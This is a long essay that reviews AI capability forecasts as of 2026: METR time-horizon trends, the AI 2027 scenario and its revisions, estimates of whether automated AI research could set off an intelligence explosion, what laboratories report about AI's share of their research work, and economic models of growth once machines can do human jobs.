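A system might take twenty minutes to finish a task that takes a person ten hours, so the horizon doesn't measure how long the system works. It is also a poor measure of reliability, which matters more for most uses. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam puts the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026, at about 4 hours. Its 50% horizon was at least 16 hours.

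Clark, in *Automating AI Research*, lists time horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. METR's first paper on time horizons, in March 2025, gave a doubling time of seven months. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave 89 days for the period since 2024, and the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) used 4 to 4.5 months.

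A working month is about 167 hours, which is 3.4 doublings from 16 hours. The dates below are counted from March 2026, when METR evaluated Mythos Preview.

| Doubling time | Months needed | Working month at 50% success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 89 days | 10 | January 2027 |
| 4 months | 14 | May 2027 |
| 7 months | 24 | March 2028 |

Requiring 80% success adds two doublings, because the starting task length drops from 16 hours to 4. At four months per doubling, that moves the date to the beginning of 2028. Clark reports that Cotra considered about 100 hours at 50% success a reasonable expectation for the end of 2026, which would require a doubling about every three and a half months.

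### Why 16 hours is the limit

In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR called measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The underlying problem, described in METR's *November 2025 progress report*, is that most of the original tasks take people eight hours or less. To find the task length at which a system's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs plenty of tasks that the system fails. Once a system completes nearly all the tasks, the estimate depends on a handful of the longest ones and on the shape of the fitted curve.

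Two curves show how much the shape matters. METR's is logistic. With a 50% horizon $h$ of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 4, it reduces to

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + t/h},$$

where $P$ is the chance of completing a task of length $t$. Ord, in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), proposed that a system has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, so that $P = 2^{-t/h}$. For an 80% chance of success, his formula gives 5.2 hours, fairly close to METR's 4. But for a task of 167 hours, METR's curve gives a success rate of 9% and Ord's gives less than 0.1%. Short tasks can hardly tell the two apart.

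METR has since added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues presented the new evidence in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's summary, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but systems do worse when a task needs judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful.

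Naam objects that real work is much harder than any such test. OpenAI and Google have published how often their AI agents succeed at tasks inside the companies. He calculates that the agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and 9 minutes long at Google. Extrapolating METR's trend gives 33 and 41 times those lengths. METR's human times come from skilled people who are new to the material, and an expert on a particular program might be up to ten times as fast, but that explains only part of the difference.

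Naam also argues that the gap is widening, but the data are less clear on this point. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the estimated success rate on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On the logistic curve above, this corresponds to the horizon nearly tripling in seven months, or doubling about every four and a half months. Naam found much slower growth at 80% success from June to October. Progress at OpenAI may therefore have been faster on long tasks that agents were mostly failing than on short ones they were supposed to do reliably. Task length also predicts success poorly at OpenAI, where agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for running finished models.

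### AI 2027

*AI 2027* (April 2025) turned forecasts like these into a month-by-month scenario. Its lead author was Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, and his co-authors included the forecaster Eli Lifland. In the scenario, a leading company builds an AI that codes as well as its best engineers, but faster and more cheaply. That AI then speeds up the research behind its successor.

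For each step between milestones, the supporting forecast uses the number of years humans would need without AI and the factor by which the AI available at the time speeds up algorithmic research.

| Milestone | Date in the scenario | Research speed-up | Human years to the next milestone | Months with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | 5 | 4 | 4.3 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | 25 | 19 | 2.9 |
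| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 250 | 95 | 1.6 |
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | 2,000 | – | – |

The last column divides the human years by the geometric mean of the speed-ups at the two ends of each step. It totals about nine months, for work that would otherwise take 118 years. This total depends far more on the speed-ups than on the human years, which could be badly wrong. Even if the last step needed 950 human years, it would take only 16 months. If a shortage of compute for experiments held the speed-ups at 25, the last two steps would take about four and a half years.

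The supporting forecast also gave weight to the possibility that each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last. Doublings of 4 months, 3.6 months, 3.24 months and so on add up to 40 months, so the horizon would become infinite by then, whatever its starting value. This is somewhat plausible, since a person who can do a ten-year project can probably do a twenty-year one. But the forecast date for a superhuman coder then depends largely on the assumed shape of the curve rather than on the data.

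The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reports that the psychologist Gary Marcus called the scenario "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo". When the scenario came out, its date for AGI was slightly earlier than Kokotajlo's own median, which had recently moved from 2027 to 2028.

### How the authors changed their minds

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, published at the end of 2025, put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. Kokotajlo said that progress seemed somewhat slower than in the scenario and that his own date was now around 2030. In February 2026 the group graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate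 the superhuman coder would arrive around March 2028 and superintelligence in the spring of 2029.

Then the dates began to move back.

| Published | Milestone | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Even chance before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely during 2027 (all the authors) |

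A company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It has a superhuman AI researcher when it would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had lost confidence in the time horizon as a basis for these dates. They wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they tracked how quickly uplift minus 1 doubles. If AI makes an engineer 1.5 times as fast today, that engineer would be 2 times as fast after one doubling, 3 times after two and 5 times after three.

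The November revision came mainly from one report. METR had spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as before, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI alone was multiplying the pace by 1.7, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given this less than a 4% chance. Their methods now put the superhuman AI researcher at these dates:

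- **Late 2027:** extrapolating the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates.
- **Mid-2028:** extrapolating how much faster people say AI makes them.
- **July to September 2027:** extrapolating research taste, or skill at choosing which experiments to run.
- **February 2027:** keeping only those runs of their full model that match METR's figure.

Because these dates draw heavily on data about one company, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors.

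They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, assuming nobody deliberately slows development. The economist Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR studied only AI research. People who forecast later dates often accept that machines will automate AI research soon but expect progress to slow afterwards for lack of data about other kinds of work, and METR's findings give them no reason to change their minds. Tadepalli also thinks that extra compute for experiments explains about as much of Anthropic's acceleration as AI does. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than 50%, although he thought people should have shortened their timelines months earlier.

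### Who expects what

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has steadily brought forward his forecast for AGI. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that he put it five to ten years away in December 2025, around 2030 or sooner in May 2026, and in 2028 or 2029 in October. The article attributes part of this change to progress with agents that carry out multistep tasks. He still thinks that AI needs to learn continuously from experience, remember more and reason more consistently. He has also acknowledged that he chose some of his urgent language to make governments take the subject seriously.

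In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a narrower forecast, estimating at least a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor with no human involvement by the end of 2028. His main argument is that AI research is mostly hard, routine engineering, such as scaling up a system, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that AI already does much of this well. He concedes that AI has not yet produced radical new ideas. AlphaGo's famous move against Lee Sedol was still the standard example of AI originality after ten years, with nothing comparably impressive to replace it, and he counts this slightly against his view.

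Both men lead companies that benefit when people believe them, but their record is better than that of most outsiders. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the public had predicted much slower progress than occurred, AI experts somewhat slower, and company leaders only a little faster. What the leaders expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

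Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, said in October that superintelligence could be a year to 18 months away, according to NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away*. Cotra, who in 2020 gave 2050 as her median date for transformative AI, wrote in November that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year", though "naively" is an important qualification. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), which quotes her, reports that most people in the AI safety community still expect the extreme risks in a few years rather than a few months.

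Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later ran Tesla's self-driving work, said in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. He thought that agents still lacked too many abilities, including continual learning, and that reliability improves slowly. In self-driving, he said, each further "nine" of reliability, from 90% to 99% to 99.9%, took about the same amount of work. Ord's half-life formula gives a similar pattern. Each extra nine makes the tasks a system can do about ten times shorter. Recovering that length takes 3.3 doublings of the horizon, or about 13 months if the horizon doubles every four months. Starting from 16 hours in March 2026, systems would reach 99% success on tasks that take a working month in the spring of 2029. Karpathy's observation about reliability is therefore compatible with METR's trend, but his ten-year forecast would require the trend to slow.

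In a 2026 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ord predicted that AI progress would slow appreciably from 2027 onwards. Much of the recent progress came from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeded. Companies could increase it very quickly while it used only a small share of their training compute. Once it uses about as much as the rest of training, further increases require far more computing, and Ord argues that each extra unit brings relatively little improvement. A slowdown would fit Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, which attributes the acceleration in three of four measures of AI ability to reasoning models, a product of this training, but it would not fit METR's finding at Anthropic if AI-assisted research really caused most of the recent acceleration there.

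Marcus thinks that making neural networks larger will not bring them to human level, because they generalise too poorly beyond their training data. In late 2024 he bet Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI, that AI would be able to do fewer than eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description, and making a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. If Marcus loses, he gives $2,000 to charity, and if Brundage loses, he gives $20,000.

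## 2025 and 2026: AI doing AI research

The *AI 2027* scenario reaches superintelligence so quickly because it assumes that AI will speed up research enormously. In 2025 and 2026, several economists and forecasters studied whether it could. They mostly examined a version of Good's argument that needs no new machines. Good wanted a larger computer and Solomonoff wanted cheaper ones, but better software can also get more work out of chips a company already owns.

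Automated researchers find better algorithms, training data and training methods, so the same chips can run more of these researchers, or more capable ones, for the next round. This cycle can repeat much faster than one that depends on hardware, because a company can deploy improved software almost at once but has to wait for factories to produce a better chip.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), published in September, is the most prominent statement of the argument. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, which are trying to automate their own research. They estimate the size of the automated workforce from the amount of text that OpenAI's chips could generate, about $10^{13}$ tokens (words or parts of words) a day. A model produces about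 500,000 tokens on a research task that takes a person a working day, so the chips could do the work of some 20 million researchers. The true number could be ten times higher or lower. The estimate assumes that an expert-level system needs no more computing power than the models of 2026, and that no computing power is reserved for paying customers. Even a tenth of the lowest figure would be 200,000 researchers, whereas the leading companies employ thousands.

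### From the growth equation to r

A large workforce makes research faster, but it doesn't follow that research will keep getting faster. For that, each round has to add researchers more quickly than the problems get harder. Ord starts from the economists' equation for the growth of technology,

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta},$$

where $A$ is the quality of the software, $L$ is the number of researchers and $\delta$ is their productivity. As before, $\lambda$ allows for duplicated work and $\beta$ for ideas getting harder to find. Dividing by $A$ gives the growth rate, $\delta L^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$. If $L$ stays the same, this falls as $A$ rises, so a fixed team of humans makes slower and slower percentage progress.

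If AI does all the research and $A$ measures its efficiency, a stock of compute $C$ runs $L = CA$ researchers, and the growth rate becomes

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{\lambda - \beta}.$$

With compute fixed, growth speeds up when $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) write this condition as $r > 1$, where $r$ is the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In this model, $r$ equals $\lambda/\beta$.

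The advantage of $r$ is that people can estimate it from the period before automation. If human researchers kept software improving at a steady percentage rate, their growing numbers must have just offset the growing difficulty. In that case, $r$ is the logarithmic growth rate of software quality divided by that of research effort. For example, one common estimate is that algorithms tripled in efficiency each year, and OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year. That is 1.6 doublings of efficiency for 1.2 doublings of staff, so $r$ is about 1.3.

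Both inputs are open to dispute. Published estimates of algorithmic progress range from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold a year for the whole process of building a model. The compute available for experiments also grew rapidly and may explain part of the progress. The table shows how these uncertainties affect $r$.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | $r$ if effort means staff, growing 2.3-fold | $r$ if effort includes compute and grows threefold |
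| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5-fold | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 3-fold | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 10-fold | 2.8 | 2.1 |

### The published estimates

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated $r$ for three subfields of AI, with central values from about 1.2 to 1.9. Davidson and Houlden (2025) also estimated $r$ in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, and Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) studied chess programs in *Estimating Idea Production*. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* collects these results.

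| Estimate | Field | Central value of $r$ | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eth and Davidson | Several | – | 1–4 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges also include values below it. For language models, the most relevant field, the whole range is above 1. But Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who published papers on a subject, which misses useful work in neighbouring fields and work that companies don't publish. Chan and colleagues also point out that compute and research effort grew together, so some of the apparent progress in software may have come from larger computers, which would make the true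 $r$ lower. Most estimates also leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training, such as teaching it to use tools, and counting these could raise $r$.

### Ten times faster in a year and a half

Chan and colleagues use these estimates to calculate how quickly progress would speed up after full automation. They average Ho and Whitfill's figures to get $\lambda = 1.40$ and $\beta = 1.01$. The growth rate then rises as $A^{0.39}$, so each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, based on a recent estimate of how fast software improvements alone raise training efficiency.

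| Doublings of software quality | Months after full automation | Pace compared with the start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 2.3 times |
| 6 | 15.1 | 5 times |
| 9 | 17.2 | 11 times |
| 12 | 18.1 | 26 times |
| Infinite | 18.8 | Infinite |

After about 17 months, progress that originally took a year takes about five weeks. This holds only if $r$ stays constant and nothing else slows progress. As in Solomonoff's model, the large speedup comes shortly before the equation breaks down, in this case less than two months before it reaches infinity. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that economists have tested such models on growth of a few percent a year, and that the models may not hold at the rates an explosion would produce.

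The value of $\lambda$ is also odd. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, although Chan and colleagues themselves list duplicated effort as a reason to expect less than double. Ord assumes that $\lambda$ is at most 1. Steady past growth is only enough to estimate the ratio $\lambda/\beta$, and the same ratio is compatible with much slower acceleration. A tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months if $\lambda$ is 1 and about 44 months if $\lambda$ is 0.5.

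But the calculation is too conservative because it assumes, for simplicity, that progress starts at its current pace. This leaves out any jump when millions of automated researchers take over from thousands of people. If that jump were large, progress could be ten times faster on the first day, whatever the value of $r$.

### What could hold the loop back

The calculation covers only one obstacle, diminishing returns to research. Chan and colleagues discuss four others but have little direct evidence for most of them.

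Compute may be the most serious constraint. AI researchers learn mainly by running experiments, and by one estimate these took 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, leaving 10% for the final training of its models. A company with a thousand times as many researchers and the same chips can't run a thousand times as many experiments of the same size. Whether this stops the loop depends on how large a useful experiment has to be. If researchers can trust a result only when the experiment uses at least 1% of the compute of a full training run, the chips for one run can support at most 100 such experiments. Better algorithms don't raise that number, because they also improve what the full run can achieve. The limit is much looser if small experiments predict the behaviour of large models, and researchers already extrapolate from very small models in some cases. Whitfill and Wu tried to settle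 the question in 2025 with data from AI companies, but their results were inconclusive.

A shortage of data is a bigger problem in some fields than in others. The supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the present rate of progress beyond 2028. Developers have partly avoided this problem in mathematics and programming, where a model can generate its own attempts and a computer can check them. AI research has some of the same advantages, since a program can often measure whether a change made training cheaper. In biology, testing a new idea may require a slow and expensive experiment.

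Tasks that AI can't do also limit the gains from tasks it can. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Cunningham and colleagues, gives the example of a system that needs two algorithms, only one of which AI can improve. If each accounts for half the computation, making one infinitely efficient only halves the total. Progress would speed up and then stall unless AI learned to improve the other. Davidson and colleagues showed in 2026 that automation can overcome such bottlenecks if it spreads to the remaining tasks quickly enough, but their model includes automated research on hardware as well as software. Nobody has good data on which tasks will remain unautomated.

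Finally, some work takes time. Training a leading model can take three months or more. At ten times the starting pace in the table, software quality would double about every two weeks, so it would rise roughly a hundredfold during one training run. To maintain that pace, developers would need to shorten the runs or keep improving a model after its main training. They already do the second, but nobody knows how much it can improve a model.

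### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists, asked a different question: is AI already improving AI strongly enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips? They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many tests of AI. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

$$r \times u \times 6.5 > 1.$$

Here $u$ is the proportional increase in research productivity from one more point on the index. The 6.5 is the number of points a model gains when algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of 2.72, or about 4.5 points per doubling. They set $r$ at 1 because they estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both roughly tripled each year. The condition then holds if one point makes research at least 15% more productive.

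They could not observe $u$ directly. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic released the older model in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made programmers more productive. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to about 9% per point, compounded. At 15% per point, the gain would have been more than ninefold.

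Cunningham and colleagues therefore conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, though it seems to be getting stronger. The 9% is very rough. They consider the fourfold estimate behind it very likely too high, and a twofold gain would give only about 4%. But it is also an average over more than a year. If productivity rose to 1.5 times its starting level over the first ten points and to four times over the last six, the average would still be 9%, but the recent figure would be nearly 18%. The threshold is uncertain too. It would be about 8% with $r$ at 1.9, the top of Ho and Whitfill's estimates, although their $r$ counts research effort differently.

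This result is consistent with the forecast of a tenfold speed-up after full automation. The loop's current strength is about 0.6 ($1 \times 0.09 \times 6.5$), because people still do much of the research and AI removes only some of their work. In Chan and colleagues' model of full automation, a 1% gain in software efficiency supplies 1% more researchers, so the last two terms multiply to 1 and the condition becomes $r > 1$. The loop could therefore be too weak in 2026 but strong enough later. If $r$ is exactly 1, however, even full automation would give only steady exponential growth.

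The two papers also use "intelligence explosion" for different events. Chan and colleagues mean a dramatic acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues mean that AI capabilities become infinite in finite time, and call the weaker event "self-sustaining acceleration". If progress became twenty times faster and then held that pace, it would be an intelligence explosion only by Chan and colleagues' definition.

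### Why progress could accelerate without reaching infinity

Ord proved a theorem about when the stronger event can happen. He treats self-improvement as a series of separate rounds. In his model, capability becomes infinite at a definite date only if it meets two conditions:

- The lengths of all the rounds, even infinitely many of them, add up to a finite time.
- The gains from the rounds add up without limit.

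Meeting one condition by a wide margin doesn't make up for failing the other. Suppose each round takes 12 months divided by its number, so the first takes 12 months, the second 6, the third 4 and the fourth 3. Ten rounds take about 3 years, a hundred just over 5 and a thousand about 7.5, and the total grows without limit even though the rounds shrink towards zero. Capability is then finite at every date, even if each round multiplies it a millionfold. If each round instead takes half as long as the last, infinitely many fit into 24 months, and capability becomes infinite even if each round adds only the same small amount.

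Under the theorem, a true singularity depends mostly on how short a round can get. Eth and Davidson considered systems that keep reducing their own training time, but did not suggest they could do so indefinitely. Some changes, such as rewriting the instructions around a model, take seconds, but Ord expects their benefits to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same.

Since he also expects the time per round to reach a lower limit, he thinks an explosion might pass through several phases. Progress would start out exponential, at human speed. As AI took over the research, the rounds would get shorter and the growth rate would climb. Once the rounds couldn't get any shorter, growth would settle into a much faster exponential and eventually level off as the possible improvements ran out.

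Even exponential growth might be dramatic if it were fast. Ord points out that a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress each year, along with many of the dangers. It would also be hard to predict how far an acceleration would go. Monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% is faster than exponential, but if the pattern continued, it would not reach infinity in any finite time. Measuring $r$ over a few years would not settle the question either, since $r$ can change later.

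### More researchers or better ones

Most of these models have another gap, which Ord notes in his own account. They let $A$ stand for efficiency, so each round produces more automated researchers of the same ability, which Ord calls a labour explosion. This assumes that more researchers can substitute for better ones, which is doubtful in research. Tadepalli points out in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that, if this were true, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models.

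Tadepalli's model separates capability from efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much work AI does on those tasks per unit of compute, which rises when AI does them better or with less compute. A software explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI does far more of the tasks it can already do, but everyone still has to wait for people to finish the rest. If only capability improves, the company spreads the same computing power over more tasks, and the automated workforce doesn't grow.

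How much the remaining human tasks matter depends on whether extra work on one task can make up for less work on another. The table shows the largest possible rise in research capacity with unlimited computing power. The middle column assumes that no such substitution is possible, and the right-hand column uses the model's central value for substitution.

| Share of research tasks AI can do | No substitution between tasks | Central assumption |
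| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 2 times | 6 times |
| 90% | 10 times | About 370 times |
| 99% | 100 times | About 130,000 times |

Tadepalli then estimates a return to research for each side, and both must be above 1 for an explosion. The return for efficiency is only 1.07 (plausible range 0.45 to 2.52), because software improvements raise efficiency about 2.5-fold a year while research staff grow by almost as much. The return for capability is 3.45 (0.60 to 8.22). In a simulation that drew every input at random from its plausible range, both returns were above 1 in 49% of runs. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the ranges reflect only the spread of published evidence.

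The capability figure depends on some strong assumptions. Tadepalli converts METR's time horizons into a share of research by assuming that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. By this method, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work, so three doublings leave about 6%. But task length was a poor predictor of whether OpenAI's agents succeeded. If some short tasks stay difficult, the human share will shrink more slowly than this method predicts.

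The efficiency figure may be more useful as a guide to what to measure. Better knowledge of how fast efficiency is improving would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens in the model, more than knowing all the other inputs together. The model leaves out compute for experiments, and a shortage of it could prevent an explosion even if both conditions hold. The model can represent AI that chooses research directions better than any person only as a gain in efficiency on that task.

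### What the laboratories report

Evidence from inside the companies shows how much of the work AI has taken over, but is less informative about how much faster progress has become. Anthropic reports that AI's share of its approved code rose from a few percent in January 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026. For a broader measure, its automation index, Anthropic divided its model research and development into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time it takes, and rated how far AI had automated it. The main result, cited by Chan and colleagues, is that AI did 1% of the work with only high-level supervision in March 2026 and 26% in August.

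That is a very fast rise, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic didn't publish the list of tasks or the individual ratings. It also used its own models for the ratings. Weighting by staff time doesn't show which tasks were holding the research back.

Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. Even if AI did 26% of the work instantly, with people doing the other 74% at their old speed, the work as a whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast. METR later estimated that Anthropic's progress in October was about twice as fast as before, so either the acceleration was recent or the two organizations measured different things.

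Other measures of productivity vary widely. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, while its staff estimated a fourfold productivity gain. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Lines of code are a poor measure of research, since AI can write long programs that add little. People also misjudge their own productivity. In 2025, METR found that experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI than without it.

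In September 2026 OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. OpenAI based this claim on its own measurements, and people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. It had also reported that the share of its research compute going to AI that writes code internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues take this growth as a sign that AI has become much more valuable to research. It shows that OpenAI was willing to devote compute to the help, but it's hard to know how much without the starting share.

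An intern works on questions that someone else has chosen, but the loop also requires AI that can judge which questions and answers are worth having. Anthropic tested part of this ability by comparing Claude's choice of next research step with a human researcher's. Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time, up from 50% for the models of 2025. Separately, an automated system came up with research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading conference, though workshops often accept weaker papers than the main conference.

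Kirgis and colleagues set a harder test in July 2026, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. A second run on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, ended similarly. Two papers are a tiny sample, and people who have already answered a question may be unusually hard to satisfy. Still, the results fit what Field and colleagues heard in their interviews, where many of the researchers expected AI to learn to carry out research before it learned to have good ideas.

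At the end of November 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that fully autonomous self-improvement did not yet exist. Whether recursive self-improvement has begun depends on the definition. Anthropic's researchers have used the term for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement, which has not happened yet. Ord also counts cases in which people still do almost all of the work, and by that definition it has been going on for years.

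## 2000 to 2026: what human-level AI would do to growth and other technologies

A company could automate all of its AI research without making anyone outside it richer or healthier. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* distinguishes narrow capabilities, such as finding cheaper ways to train a model, from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy, and notes that the narrow ones could accelerate without the broad ones. Transhumanists need the broad capabilities. Since well before AI could do any research, economists have studied the closely related question of what happens to growth when machines can do people's jobs.

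### Growth in steps

One answer came from Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), in which he fitted curves to estimates of world output over two million years. His preferred curve has three periods of exponential growth, each far faster than the one before. The figures below come from his May 2000 revision.

| Period | Time for output to double | Speed compared with the previous period |
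| --- | --- | --- |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | About 150 times (measured against the growth of animal brains) |
| Farming | 909 years | About 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | About 145 times |

If the next period is faster by one of the same three factors, the economy will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. The 6.3-year doubling time is the one the curve is approaching. World output was actually doubling about every 15 years, which Hanson attributes to the industrial transition still being under way.

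The narrow range is misleading. A simpler model in the same paper, a sum of four exponentials, fits almost as well but allows doubling times from less than three weeks to four years. Three transitions are also very few to extrapolate from. In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson forecast more loosely that within about a century, the world will take less than five years to switch to an economy that doubles every month or faster.

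The pattern doesn't show what would cause the switch. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson suggested machine intelligence at human level or above. But for an economy to double every two weeks, that intelligence would also have to find a way to double the number of power stations, chip factories and mines just as often, or to manage without them.

### Machines as workers

A mechanism appears in Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, from 2001. In this model, output depends on labour, computers and all other capital. Steady growth is

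$$g = \frac{a + \alpha h + \gamma p}{1 - \beta - \gamma},$$

where $a$ is the growth rate of general technology, $h$ that of the human population, and $p$ the rate at which computers get cheaper. The weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ measure how much output depends on human labour, other capital and computers.

Hanson set $a$ at 1% a year and $h$ at 1.5%, and assumed that computer prices halve every two years, which makes $p$ about 35%. With weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.02, growth is 4.3% a year. If computers can do any job a person can do, at a competitive price, the 0.25 moves from people to computers, so $\alpha$ falls to zero and $\gamma$ rises to 0.27. Growth then rises to 45% a year, and output doubles every 18 months.

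Nothing in the model becomes more intelligent, and computers improve no faster than before. Growth rises because the economy can buy more machine workers whenever it needs them, whereas the human population grows slowly regardless of spending. If prices halve every two and a half years, closer to the pace Epoch measured for graphics chips, the formula still gives 37% growth. The formula leaves out building time because Hanson assumed people could produce new machines instantly.

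In this model, human wages eventually fall as fast as computer prices, because employers won't pay a person more than the cost of a machine that does the same work. People can still grow richer if they own enough capital. Hanson also considered the case in which customers insist on human service for some jobs. Giving human labor a weight of 0.05 instead of zero lengthens the economy's doubling time only from 18 months to 27.

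### One task left to people

That mild result comes from Hanson's assumption that enough machine work can always make up for a shortage of human work. The assumption is built into the standard formula he used, the Cobb-Douglas production function. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Aghion, Jones and Jones model what happens when machine work can't make up for the shortage, and the weakest tasks hold back the rest of production.

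Suppose 100 workers make 100 units of a product a day. The work consists of ten tasks in fixed proportions, with ten workers on each.

1. Machines take over nine of the tasks and can do any amount of them at almost no cost.
2. The 90 displaced workers move to the tenth task, which now has 100 workers.
3. Output rises to 1,000 units a day and stops there. Making the machines a million times faster adds nothing.

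If machines then learn to do half of the remaining task, output doubles to 2,000. If they take over half of what is left every ten years, output doubles every ten years, which is growth of about 7% a year. The human share of the tasks shrinks towards zero, but growth does not accelerate. The number of people limits output until machines take over the last piece. After that, the limit is the number of machines, which the economy can increase.

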